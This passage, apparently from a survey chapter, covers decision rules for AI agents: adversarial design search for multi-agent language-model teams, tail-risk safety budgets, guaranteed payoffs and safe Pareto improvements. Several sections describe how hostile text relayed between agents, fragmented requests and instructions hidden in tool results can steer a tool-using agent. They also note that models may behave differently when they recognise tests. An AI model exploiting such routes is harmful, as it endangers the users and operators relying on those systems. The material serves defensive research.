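These effects limit how far Malenfant's percentages apply to agents at work. An agent that reviews a colleague's code usually sees a task, some instructions and perhaps a limit on time or computing, not a statement that a warning will lower its payoff by 0.10 and that silence is worth 0.35. Stating the trade-off in numbers seems to make several models more self-interested, so the scripted test might understate how often they would help in ordinary work. But Fable almost always helped when it had the numbers and a scripted partner, and rarely helped in the full game, so a designer can't simply correct the percentages in one direction.

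Other features of a setting can also affect how models behave. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) varied the game, the moral context, the opponent and whether the agent's survival was at stake, and found no model that behaved morally throughout. Models might also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34% of cases. This is reassuring, but the search would miss cases where a model recognised a test without writing it down.

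Games with stated payoffs are much better for separating the causes of behavior than for predicting how often it occurs. Because the payoffs were explicit, Malenfant could show that Fable understood its private interest and acted against it, which would have been impossible to establish from an ordinary work log. Malenfant also controlled the unsafe option, and changing it revealed that a team with a perfect record had stopped checking for danger. A company could use the same method on its own agents by planting known faults in real tasks and counting how often one agent finds a fault, warns the affected agent, and has the warning heeded. The company could then estimate the probabilities it needs to calculate expected utility for the prompts, costs and teammates its agents actually have.

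## Language-agent systems designed for worst cases and rare losses

Expected utility lets frequent successes outweigh a disaster if the disaster is unlikely enough. This trade-off is hard to calculate when an attacker is trying to cause the disaster, because its probability then depends on what the attacker does, or when the disaster is so rare that ordinary tests never produce it. Researchers published two alternatives for language-model agents in 2026. One judges a team of agents by how well it withstands the most harmful attack a search can find. The other limits tail risk, the size of the losses in the worst small fraction of cases, across the steps of an agent's work.

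### How a team can fail when every agent passes its check

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review 197 works on the security of systems in which several language-model agents work together. (This Yang is not the designer of the robot hierarchy.) Checking each agent separately would miss many of the failures they describe. In one, text from outside enters the system, trusted agents pass it along as part of a task, and it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. The system allows the text in, the task looks reasonable, and the last agent has permission to act on requests from its immediate sender, so only someone who follows the whole chain can see that an outsider is directing a powerful tool.

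Other failures come from combining things that are harmless separately. Fragments of a request can together form a dangerous instruction, several permitted views of some data can reveal a secret, and a set of true reports can lead a group to a false conclusion. A filter that checks messages individually will miss these failures.

Blocking one step may not stop an attack, because it may reach the same tool by another route. If the agents have already copied a harmful instruction into shared memory, removing the agent that introduced it doesn't remove the copies.

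The evidence that teamwork itself causes the harm is weaker than the number of works, 197, might suggest. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found 21 that studied failures a single agent could also have had. Only six of those 21 compared the team with a single agent. The other 15 show that a team can fail under attack, but a single agent doing the same job might have failed just as often.

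### MaMa's two-sided search

*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) tests whole teams of agents by having two language models play against each other. The first, the Meta-Agent, designs a team by choosing its agents, each agent's instructions and tools, and which agents can talk to each other. The second, the Meta-Adversary, studies the design, picks one agent and replaces its instructions with harmful ones, but can't change the tools or connections. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

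The Meta-Agent's aim is to solve

$$\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}[q(a)] + \eta\,\min_{a'}\mathbb{E}[s(a')]$$

where *q*(*a*) is the quality of design *a*'s work when nobody attacks it, *a′* is a version of the design with one harmful agent, *s*(*a′*) is that version's safety, and η is the weight on safety. The search approximates the solution in 25 rounds:

1. The Meta-Agent takes an earlier design, usually a high-scoring one, reads about the strongest attacks on it, and makes a change.
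2. The program runs the new design without an attack and scores its work.
3. The Meta-Adversary tries 25 attacks, learning from the most successful ones as it goes.
4. The program stores the design with its scores and the five strongest attacks.

At the end, the program keeps the design with the highest total score.

This is still a weighted sum, but it doesn't include the probability of an attack. Suppose design X scores 4.5 for quality and 2 for safety under attack, while design Y scores 4 for both. With η at 1, the value that Nöther and colleagues used, Y wins by 8 to 6.5. A designer could instead use expected utility, counting only quality when there is no attack and only safety when there is one. If a point of safety is worth a point of quality, Y is then better only when the chance of an attack is above 20%. If a point of safety is worth ten points of quality, the break-even probability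 is about 2.4%. In general, η corresponds to *pv*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of an attack and *v* is the value of a safety point in quality points. Choosing η therefore involves an implicit judgement about both *p* and *v*.

### Safety and task scores

Nöther and colleagues tested MaMa in six multi-agent environments. Four simulate a travel-booking service, a personal assistant that can make bank transfers, a financial newspaper and a small software company. Language-model judges scored each run from 1 to 5 for quality and for safety, and their scores agreed well with human ratings of 50 sample runs.

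The safety scores below compare MaMa's designs with systems that use common safeguards:

| Environment | Common safeguards, no attack | Common safeguards, under attack | MaMa's design, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

In the last two environments, MaMa's designs were about as safe under attack as the ordinary systems were without an attack. The best designs often had one agent request each action, another draft it and a third approve it, so a single harmful agent couldn't act alone.

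To test whether this safety reduced task performance, Nöther and colleagues also ran the search without the Meta-Adversary, so that it optimised for task success alone. They report that MaMa's designs were much safer in every environment, with similar and in some cases higher quality, but they plot this comparison without giving the numbers.

The higher quality is a reason for some caution. A perfect search for quality alone would find designs at least as high in quality as those from a search that also required safety. The quality-only search must therefore have missed better designs, and a stronger one might have shown that requiring safety lowers quality. The quality score also leaves out the time and computing that extra reviewers use, although a cap of 50 messages and tool calls per run limited the teams' growth.

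A further test gave the attacker a particular harmful action that it had to make a particular agent perform. One rival defence, Guardian Agents, inspects messages and tool calls and stops the run when it finds a malicious one. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Environment | Common safeguards | Guardian Agents | MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 31% | 15% |
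| Financial articles | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Code generation | 47% | 45% | 25% |

Inspecting individual messages and actions helped only a little, which fits the argument in *SoK*. Reorganising the team helped much more, but a quarter of the attacks on the software company still worked.

### A worst case is only the worst one found

The true worst case for a design is at least as bad as the worst attack a search finds, and it may be far worse, depending on the attacker used. Nöther and colleagues tried six language models as attackers in the travel environment. The average safety score over the five strongest attacks was 2.2 with Gemma 3 and 4.84 with Mistral 7B. A designer who had used only Mistral would have concluded that the system was almost perfectly safe.

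Choosing the highest-scoring design makes this worse, since some designs score well only because the attacker happened to miss their weaknesses. Testing the finished designs against a new attacker is a good check. When Gemma 3 attacked them, the software company's safety score fell from 4.63 to 4.0, while the other three scores stayed the same or rose.

The designs also held up fairly well against threats that the search hadn't included. The search had used only one harmful agent, but most designs stayed safe with up to three. Most became much less safe with more than three, when harmful agents often outnumbered the others. Instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in under 1% of attempts against the travel team, compared with 10% against Guardian Agents. Against the software company, they succeeded in 9.7% of attempts, which was no better than with simpler defences.

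None of these tests covers an attacker who controls the coordinator, the shared memory or message routing, all of which appear as threats in the review by Yang and colleagues. A designer could add such attacks to the search, but the search already took two to five days per environment on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

### Two workflows with the same average loss

A worst-case search can also lead a designer to give up a lot of useful work to guard against something that will almost never happen. Measures of tail risk avoid this by using probabilities, but they concentrate on the bad end of the range. The two most common come from finance. Value at risk at level α is the smallest amount that the loss *L* stays at or below with probability at least α:

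$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{z : P(L \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

(For rewards, the bad tail is the low end, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly averages the lowest rewards.)

Suppose a company has two workflows for paying invoices. Workflow A loses $50 in half of its runs and $150 in the other half. Workflow B loses nothing in 96% of runs, $500 in 3% and $8,500 in 1%.

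| Measure | Workflow A | Workflow B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $100 | $100 |
| Value at risk, 95% | $150 | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | $150 | $2,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% | $150 | $500 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% | $150 | $8,500 |

Averages don't distinguish the two designs. B looks better on value at risk at 95%, because its losses occur in fewer than one run in twenty and the measure excludes losses that rare. Conditional value at risk includes them by averaging the worst 5% of runs. For B, these are the 1% of runs that lose $8,500, the 3% that lose $500 and another 1% that lose nothing, so the average loss is $2,000. Since a limit on value at risk can lead to choosing a design with rare but very large losses, conditional value at risk is usually the better choice for safety.

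### A running budget for tail risk

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a measure of this kind to one agent working through several steps. Their system, TAS, gives the agent a single safety budget for the whole job, normally 20 units. Before each step, it does the following:

1. It generates 200 possible results of the action that the agent proposes and estimates the safety cost of each.
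2. It averages the highest 5% of those costs, with slightly more weight on the worst.
3. It allows the step if this average fits within the remaining budget, then deducts the step's actual cost.
4. If the average is too high, it rejects the action and the agent tries another. After repeated failures, for example three, it ends the job with a safe reply.

Suppose an agent has used 8 of its 20 units and proposes a step with a tail cost of 15. TAS would have allowed that step at the start but rejects it now, because only 12 units remain. A separate limit on each step couldn't account for earlier risks.

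The safety costs come partly from fixed rules about the type of tool, private data and outside recipients. Under these rules, a simple web search has a safety cost of 0.4, while sending an email to an outside address has one of at least 38.9, almost twice the entire budget. The system then adjusts the cost using a language model's assessment. Much of the system's caution therefore depends on these costs, which are set before it calculates tail risk.

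Actual harm can exceed the budget, because the budget limits only the average of the worst 5% of results. The 95% level also applies to each step separately. If a job has 20 independent steps, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them has a result in its own worst 5%.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS with each of four large language models. Attacks through the user's request succeeded 45% of the time on average, down from 77% without a defence. For attacks hidden in material the agent retrieved, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. When nobody attacked them, the agents completed 64% of their tasks with TAS and 62% without it.

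### Trading usefulness for safety

The budget and the quantile cutoff, which sets where the tail begins, control how cautious TAS is. Pan and colleagues first varied the budget from 5 to 10,000 while averaging over the worst 5% of costs. A larger budget let the agents finish more tasks, but more attacks succeeded. They then kept the budget at 20 and varied the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.99. Lowering the cutoff had the same effect as raising the budget, because the average then includes more ordinary results. In the invoice example, workflow B's conditional value at risk is $2,000 at a cutoff of 0.95 but only $200 at 0.5, so a $500 limit would block B at 0.95 and allow it at 0.5.

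They recommend a budget of about 20 and a cutoff of about 0.95. Both values are based on attacks made through the user's request, and an agent with different tools might need different values.

The researchers also replaced the tail measure with a plain average. Attacks through the user's request then succeeded 79% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. They conclude that averages miss rare, serious failures, which is true in principle. But an average is never higher than the corresponding tail measure, so if the budget stayed at 20, the agent faced a looser limit. In a fairer test, they would have reduced the budget until both versions blocked the same number of harmless actions.

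Another of their comparisons is hard to explain. Removing the extra weight on the worst costs raised the success rate of the same attacks from 45% to 62.5%. But the largest weight in the tail is only about 5% greater than the smallest, so the full measure is already almost identical to conditional value at risk. Either the version without the extra weight differed in some other way, or the results vary a lot between runs.

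It isn't clear how much useful work TAS prevents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool results, Pan and colleagues report that TAS wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless cases with GPT-4o. But this figure exactly equals the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete. By the same measure, an agent with no defence has a rate of 43.3%, even though it cannot flag anything. TAS completed more tasks than the undefended agent with GPT-4o, and nearly the same number with the newer GPT-5.2. The clearest drawback of TAS is that it increased computation to 2.34 times the normal amount.

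### Estimating losses that hardly ever happen

A sample of 200 results will often miss a rare disaster. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, the sample will contain no example 82% of the time, and TAS will then probably allow the action. With GPT-4o, larger samples reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's request from 69% with one result to 55% with 100 and 40% with 200. But a larger sample doesn't help if the scoring rules treat a harmful result as harmless.

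*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to study rare outputs with fewer samples. The method creates an unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for how much more likely each answer is from the unsafe version than from the original. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time. But it measures one model's answers to one query, and a job with several steps or agents has many more ways to go wrong.

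Past data may also stop being relevant. *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that the standard financial measures assume stable distributions and known correlations. The distribution changes when an attacker finds a new method or a company gives its agents a new tool.

### Budgets for episodes and for fleets

A harm budget also needs the right unit. If an agent takes 20 steps in every job and always leaks private data in one of them, only 5% of its steps are harmful, but every job includes a leak. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in recorded runs of single agents on AgentDojo. The rate of harmful steps stayed within its limit, but at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in as many jobs as with no limit.

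Their own method stops an agent when a risk score passes a threshold, and counts whether any harm occurred before that point in the job. It uses the loosest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + H}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where *H* is the number of harmful jobs among *n* recorded ones and α is the budget. With 492 recorded jobs and a budget of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 23 harmful ones. This is a limit on average harm, like those in team training, so a trivial leak counts as much as a catastrophic one. It kept average harm within the budget, but at strict budgets it stopped almost every job, especially with one of the two models.

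Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, extend the idea to many agents, using simulated purchasing agents instead of language models. Fifty agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner will tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. When a price alert prompts them all to buy, every order passes its own check, but the total loss averages 2.4 times the tolerance. With a thousand agents, it reaches 48 times. The individual checks also let through all of a $1.5 million transfer that colluding agents had split into small orders, while a shared budget stopped it at $459,000.

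The shared budget charges each order 52% of its value, the 95th percentile of its possible loss, and blocks any order that would take the total over $250,000. This kept losses within the owner's tolerance in all 300 simulated runs. But the average order loses only 25% of its value, so losses averaged 48% of the tolerance, and only 14% of the orders in the buying rush went through. The unused half provides a margin for error, though a single event that made many orders lose value together could eliminate it. Raising the budget let more orders through, but raising it beyond about one and a half times the tolerance also increased the risk that losses would exceed the tolerance.

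## Guaranteed payoffs and the gains from cooperation

A loss budget protects an owner from their own agents. An agent also deals with strangers who may exploit its help, and it often can't estimate well how likely that is. Malenfant's language models had this problem when they had to pay for a warning without knowing whether their teammate would do the same. In such cases, safety can mean limiting what an agent loses if nobody else cooperates.

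The usual limit is the agent's guaranteed payoff, the most it can be sure of getting whatever the others do:

$$v_i = \max_{\sigma_i}\,\min_{\sigma_{-i}}\; E[u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is agent *i*'s strategy, which may involve chance, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is everyone else's strategies. The agent finds the worst result each of its strategies could have and picks the strategy whose worst result is best. It needs no probabilities for what the others will do.

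Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, use these payoffs for two standard games:

| Agent's action | Stag hunt, partner cooperates | Stag hunt, partner defects | Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Defect | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the stag hunt, an agent that cooperates with probability *p* expects (1 − *p*)/4 if its partner defects. This is highest when *p* is zero, so the guaranteed payoff is 0.25, which an agent can secure only by never cooperating. Two agents that both secure this payoff get 0.25 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. An agent that maximised expected utility would cooperate if it thought its partner was more than 50% likely to cooperate. The guaranteed payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is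 also 0.25.

### Sharing two communication lines

An agent sometimes gives up much less than this by insisting on the guarantee. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, compares an agent's guaranteed payoff with its payoff in a Nash equilibrium. He does so because an agent playing its part in an equilibrium depends on the others playing theirs, and they may malfunction or reason badly.

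Suppose 300 agents each have to send a message along one of two lines. The fast line is worth 1,800 and the slow line 900, each shared equally among its users. In equilibrium, 200 agents use the fast line and 100 use the slow one. Everyone gets 9, and nobody gains by switching. But an agent that takes the fast line gets only 6 if all the others take it too.

Tennenholtz's safe strategy is to choose the fast line with probability one third and the slow line with probability two thirds. Ignoring the small effect of the agent's own message, it pays as follows:

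| Where the others go | Fast line pays | Slow line pays | Safe strategy pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the fast line | 6 | 900 | 602 |
| 200 fast, 100 slow | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 150 fast, 150 slow | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 100 fast, 200 slow | 18 | 4.5 | 9 |

The worst case is an even split, which still gives a payoff of 8, or 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. The strategy works because the others can't crowd both lines at once.

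In general, let the fast line be worth *X*, the slow line α*X*, and the number of agents *n*. The equilibrium payoff is about (1 + α)*X*/*n*. The safe strategy chooses the fast line with probability α/(1 + α), and if a share β of the others use the slow line, it pays about

$$\frac{\alpha X}{(1+\alpha)\,n}\left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)$$

This is lowest when β is one half. Dividing that minimum by the equilibrium payoff gives 4α/(1 + α)², which is 8/9 when the slow line is half as fast as the fast one and 99% when it is 80% as fast. When there are many agents, an agent can therefore guarantee at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff if the slow line is at least half as fast as the fast one. The agent has to know the relative speeds, and users of a line must share its value equally. For two lines of any speeds, Tennenholtz proves a guarantee of at least 3/4, partly by having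 the agent always take the fast line when the slow one is less than a third as fast. In a first-price auction with many bidders, each can secure only about 37% of their equilibrium payoff, assuming that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them.

Securing a high percentage of the equilibrium payoff means little if the equilibrium is poor. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that always defects secures 100% of its equilibrium payoff, but only a third of what it would get from mutual cooperation. With just two agents and two lines, the guaranteed payoff equals that of the equilibrium in which both choose at random, and both would get more in the equilibria where they take different lines.

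### Risking only what cooperation has earned

Roman and colleagues start from the conflict in the two small games. An agent that cooperates with probability *p* can lose up to *p*/4 compared with its guarantee, so a perfectly safe agent can't cooperate at all. They therefore let the agent fall short of its guarantee by a small amount ε, which they call risk capital, after the money an investor is willing to lose. After each round, the agent adds whatever it expected to earn above its guarantee, or subtracts the shortfall:

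$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\varepsilon + E[u_i] - v_i,\; 1\big)$$

This builds on an earlier rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm, under which an agent risks only what it has won in expectation.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the capital grows. With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates with probability *p* while its partner cooperates with probability *q* has an expected payoff of 0.25 − *p*/4 + 3*q*/4. Suppose the agent starts with a capital of 0.01 and always cooperates as much as its capital ε covers, so *p* is 4ε, up to a maximum of 1. Its partner defects in the first round and then copies the agent's previous probability of cooperating.

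| Round | Capital at the start | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 4% | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 12% | 0% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 12% | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 36% | 0% | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 36% | +0.27 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 100% | 0% | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 8% | 100% | +0.73 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 100% | 8% | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% | +0.44 (reaches the cap of 1) |

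At first the capital triples every two rounds, because the agent gives up 0.25 for each unit of cooperation and gains 0.75 from the partner's reply. From round 9 on, the agent always cooperates. If the partner had always defected, the agent would have lost 0.01 in the first round and never cooperated again. With no starting capital, both would have defected forever, since neither would have cooperated first.

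(The table simplifies the rule. In Roman and colleagues' version, the agent gives weight 1 − ε to the belief that its opponent is out to hurt it and weight ε to the belief that its opponent will repay cooperation, then plays the best response to that mixture.)

Their theorem puts a lower limit on what safety costs when the partner repays cooperation. Any agent with risk capital ε must wait before it can cooperate fully, and the wait is at least about

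$$I = \lceil -\log_{\Phi} \varepsilon \rceil, \qquad \Phi = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4C}}{2}$$

rounds, where *C* is what a unit of cooperation brings back divided by what it can lose. Here *C* is 3 and Φ is about 2.3, which gives 6 rounds for a capital of 0.01 and 12 for 0.0001. Cutting the risk by a factor of 100 therefore adds only about six rounds. The loss doesn't grow with the length of the game after that, so in a long game it is a tiny share of the total.

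The proof mistakenly starts the agent's probability of cooperating at ε, when its own formula allows 4ε for a capital of ε in this game. The true minimum is therefore one or two rounds shorter, but the logarithm is unchanged.

### How the trained agents scored

Roman and colleagues then trained neural networks to follow the rule, which they call ARCTIC, and had them play 100 rounds. The score is 25 in either game if both sides always defect. If both always cooperate, it is 75 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt.

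| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma, with a copy | Prisoner's dilemma, with a defector | Stag hunt, with a copy | Stag hunt, with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Learner that expects others to repay cooperation | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 0 | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

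ARCTIC was well protected against the defector, losing less than half a point in every case. It was less successful at cooperating. Without starting capital, two ARCTIC agents gained almost nothing from the stag hunt, where ordinary learners cooperated nearly all the time. A starting capital of 1, enough to cover being exploited four times, raised the stag hunt score from 27 to 73 and lowered the score against the defector by a quarter of a point, which seems an excellent trade-off. The pair still scored well below 100. The theorem assumes a partner that reciprocates cooperation promptly, whereas a copy of ARCTIC is as cautious as the agent it plays.

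The rule also limits losses without ensuring a fair share, as Roman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent has built up capital in the prisoner's dilemma and now always cooperates, while its partner cooperates 40% of the time. The agent expects 0.30 per round and the partner 0.90. Since 0.30 is above the guarantee of 0.25, the agent's capital keeps growing and it has no reason under the rule to stop cooperating. An agent also has to know its guaranteed payoff to use the rule, and this is easy to work out in a game with four outcomes but may be very hard in a realistic one.

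### Improving on whatever would have happened

Another approach is to change the game before anyone plays it. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such a change safe if it improves on the default result no matter how the parties would have played.

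In their example, two countries want the same desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or hold back, and both would normally raise an army. If both demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, they get 1 each. The parliaments trust their commissions but can't predict what they will do, so they can't calculate the expected utility of leaving the matter to them.

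The parliaments can still improve on this if each tells its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, on condition that the other parliament does the same. The commissions then face a game with exactly the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But a clash without armies is really worth 1 to each country, while a war would be worth −3, and every other result stays the same. If each commission would have demanded the desert with probability one quarter, which is the symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The new instructions can't do worse, whatever that probability is.

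The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to accept for a program than for a politician who knows that the clash is now harmless. The parliaments must also be able to make the instructions binding and visible.

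The desert example is convenient because the countries have a harmless way to clash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players, which helps in games that lack this. In one version of chicken, two drivers get −9 each if they crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only the second driver swerves, the first gets 6 and the second gets 1. If only the first swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 5. These last payoffs total 6, one less than the best possible total. The drivers can therefore agree that whenever this outcome comes up, they will carry out the 6-and-1 outcome instead and the first driver will pay the second 4. The second driver still gets 5, and the first gets 2 instead of 1.

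They can't do much about the crash, however. Without changing the game's structure, the agreement can raise the crash's payoffs only from −9 and −9 to −6 and −9, so the drivers must still go through with about 88% of crashes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and found that payments made these improvements much more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because money can shift the gains from one player to the other.

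### Agents that do have probabilities

Agents that maximise expected utility usually have beliefs about what the others will do, and may prefer to take a risk based on those beliefs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether such agents would accept a safe improvement. The agents in the paper are programs that can read each other's code before acting.

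Suppose two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting between their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get nothing. If each assistant thinks the other will probably give way, each is right, given its beliefs, to insist on its own user's favourite slot, and the meeting never happens.

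A renegotiating program first works out what the two default programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they take it. Otherwise they stick to their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to do worse by adding this step, provided the agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

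The agents could still fail to propose the same improvement, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by having each program offer a set of acceptable results that depends on the other's program. They prove that, under similar assumptions, agents have no reason to refuse an arrangement that gives each of them at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling game, this lowest payoff is 1 for each agent. The ordinary guaranteed payoff is only 3/7, and an assistant would have to choose slots at random to secure it.

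The guarantee of 3/7 holds against any opponent, while the guarantee of 1 depends on both agents using such programs and on their beliefs about each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee anything better than this bound.

### When others can see the caution

Agents may bargain harder when they know a fallback is guaranteed. Suppose an assistant thinks the other will give way with probability *q*. Without renegotiation, insisting on its own slot is worth 3*q* and giving way is worth 1 − *q*, so it should insist when *q* is above one quarter. If slot 3 replaces every failed meeting, insisting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) and giving way is worth 1, so it should insist for any *q* above zero. If both assistants reason like this, they always get 1 each and never reach the outcomes worth 3 to one and 1 to the other.

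The theorem excludes this by assumption. In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked when they wrote the paper, accepts that the published algorithm invites exploitation because it offers the fallback unconditionally. The Center proposes offering it only to agents that don't bargain harder as a result. An agent would then have to verify what the other would have demanded without the fallback, which is much harder than reading its current demand.

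The same problem arises on the road if drivers learn that autonomous vehicles always give way. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) modelled this with simulated drivers in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*. In each encounter, a driver and a vehicle each act either cautiously or aggressively. The vehicles use worst-case safe control, which here means they are always cautious. Over many encounters, the drivers shift towards whichever behaviour has earned them more.

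They all become aggressive in the end, but this follows directly from the assumption that aggression towards a cautious vehicle pays better than caution. The more informative result is what happens to the risk. Zhang and colleagues set up four types of encounter, and their payoff tables imply these rates of harmful events, such as crashes, per 100,000 encounters:

| Type of encounter | Driver and vehicle both cautious | Driver aggressive, vehicle cautious | Change |
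|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection with stop signs | 78 | 109 | +40% |
| Narrow road with a constant hazard, such as falling rocks | 147 | 134 | −9% |
| Lane change | 58 | 73 | +26% |
| High-speed lane change | 57 | 44 | −23% |

Exploitation raised the risk in two of the four types and lowered it in the other two, where hesitation is dangerous. All the figures come from one simulated narrow road, with settings chosen to represent each type.

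In the intersection case, the vehicle can guarantee itself a payoff of 17.9 by always giving way. If both the vehicle and the driver were cautious, each would get 65.5. Once drivers have adapted to the vehicle's caution, its worst case becomes the normal outcome, with 17.9 for the vehicle and 96.8 for the driver.

Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the vehicles give way slightly less often. At the intersection, a driver does better by being cautious than by being aggressive as long as the vehicles give way less than about 74% of the time. If the vehicles stay just below that threshold, all the drivers become cautious, and the rate of harmful events settles at about 86 per 100,000 instead of 109.

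This looks easier than it would be because of several assumptions: drivers consider only their own reward, ignore the risk of a rare crash, and have met enough vehicles to know how often those vehicles give way; the payoffs never change; and nobody changes their mind during an encounter. A driver who worried about crashing might stay cautious even with vehicles that always gave way. Still, some evidence from real people suggests that steady cooperation attracts exploitation. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which bots always cooperated with the people in a network, and most of the people eventually defected.

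The period before drivers adapt could also be dangerous. When a vehicle refuses to give way to a driver who is still aggressive, the rate is 147 per 100,000, the highest of any combination at the intersection. Zhang and colleagues leave the safety of this early period to later work. A manufacturer would also have to justify to others, including the people it hits, a car that deliberately refuses to give way in a quarter of its encounters.

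## Groups whose members disagree about the probabilities

The two scheduling assistants' meeting never happened because each wrongly expected the other to give way. Opposite beliefs can also lead a group to agree on a plan that is certain to hurt it. Suppose a plan gives agent 1 a payoff of 10 if some event happens and −12 if it doesn't, while agent 2 gets −12 if the event happens and 10 if it doesn't. Agent 1 gives the event a probability of 0.8, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. Agent 2 gives the event a probability of 0.2, so its expected payoff is also 5.6. Both vote for the plan, though their combined payoff will be −2 whatever happens.

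Agent 1 gains on average only if the event's probability is above 0.545, and agent 2 only if it is below 0.455, so no single probability would make both gain on average. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They agree to the duel because they disagree both about who should win and about who probably will. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

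### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up the members' utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It has four assumptions:

- Every member ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The group also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- Everyone accepts the same probabilities for each gamble.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

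The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

$$U_G = \sum_i w_i U_i + c$$

The last assumption means that the group's expected utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The same is true of the group. This can hold for every pair of gambles and every coin only if the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

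The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They are all positive if the group must also prefer any gamble that is better for one member and no worse for the others. But a group that accepts the theorem's assumptions can't use the worst-off rule. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts how the theorem has led to long arguments about its ethical meaning and about equality.

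Assuming shared probabilities is reasonable for robots that use the same map and model of the world, but much less so for agents with different sensors, training or owners. Gilboa and colleagues point out that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people disagree widely about how to get them.

### When members differ in both values and beliefs

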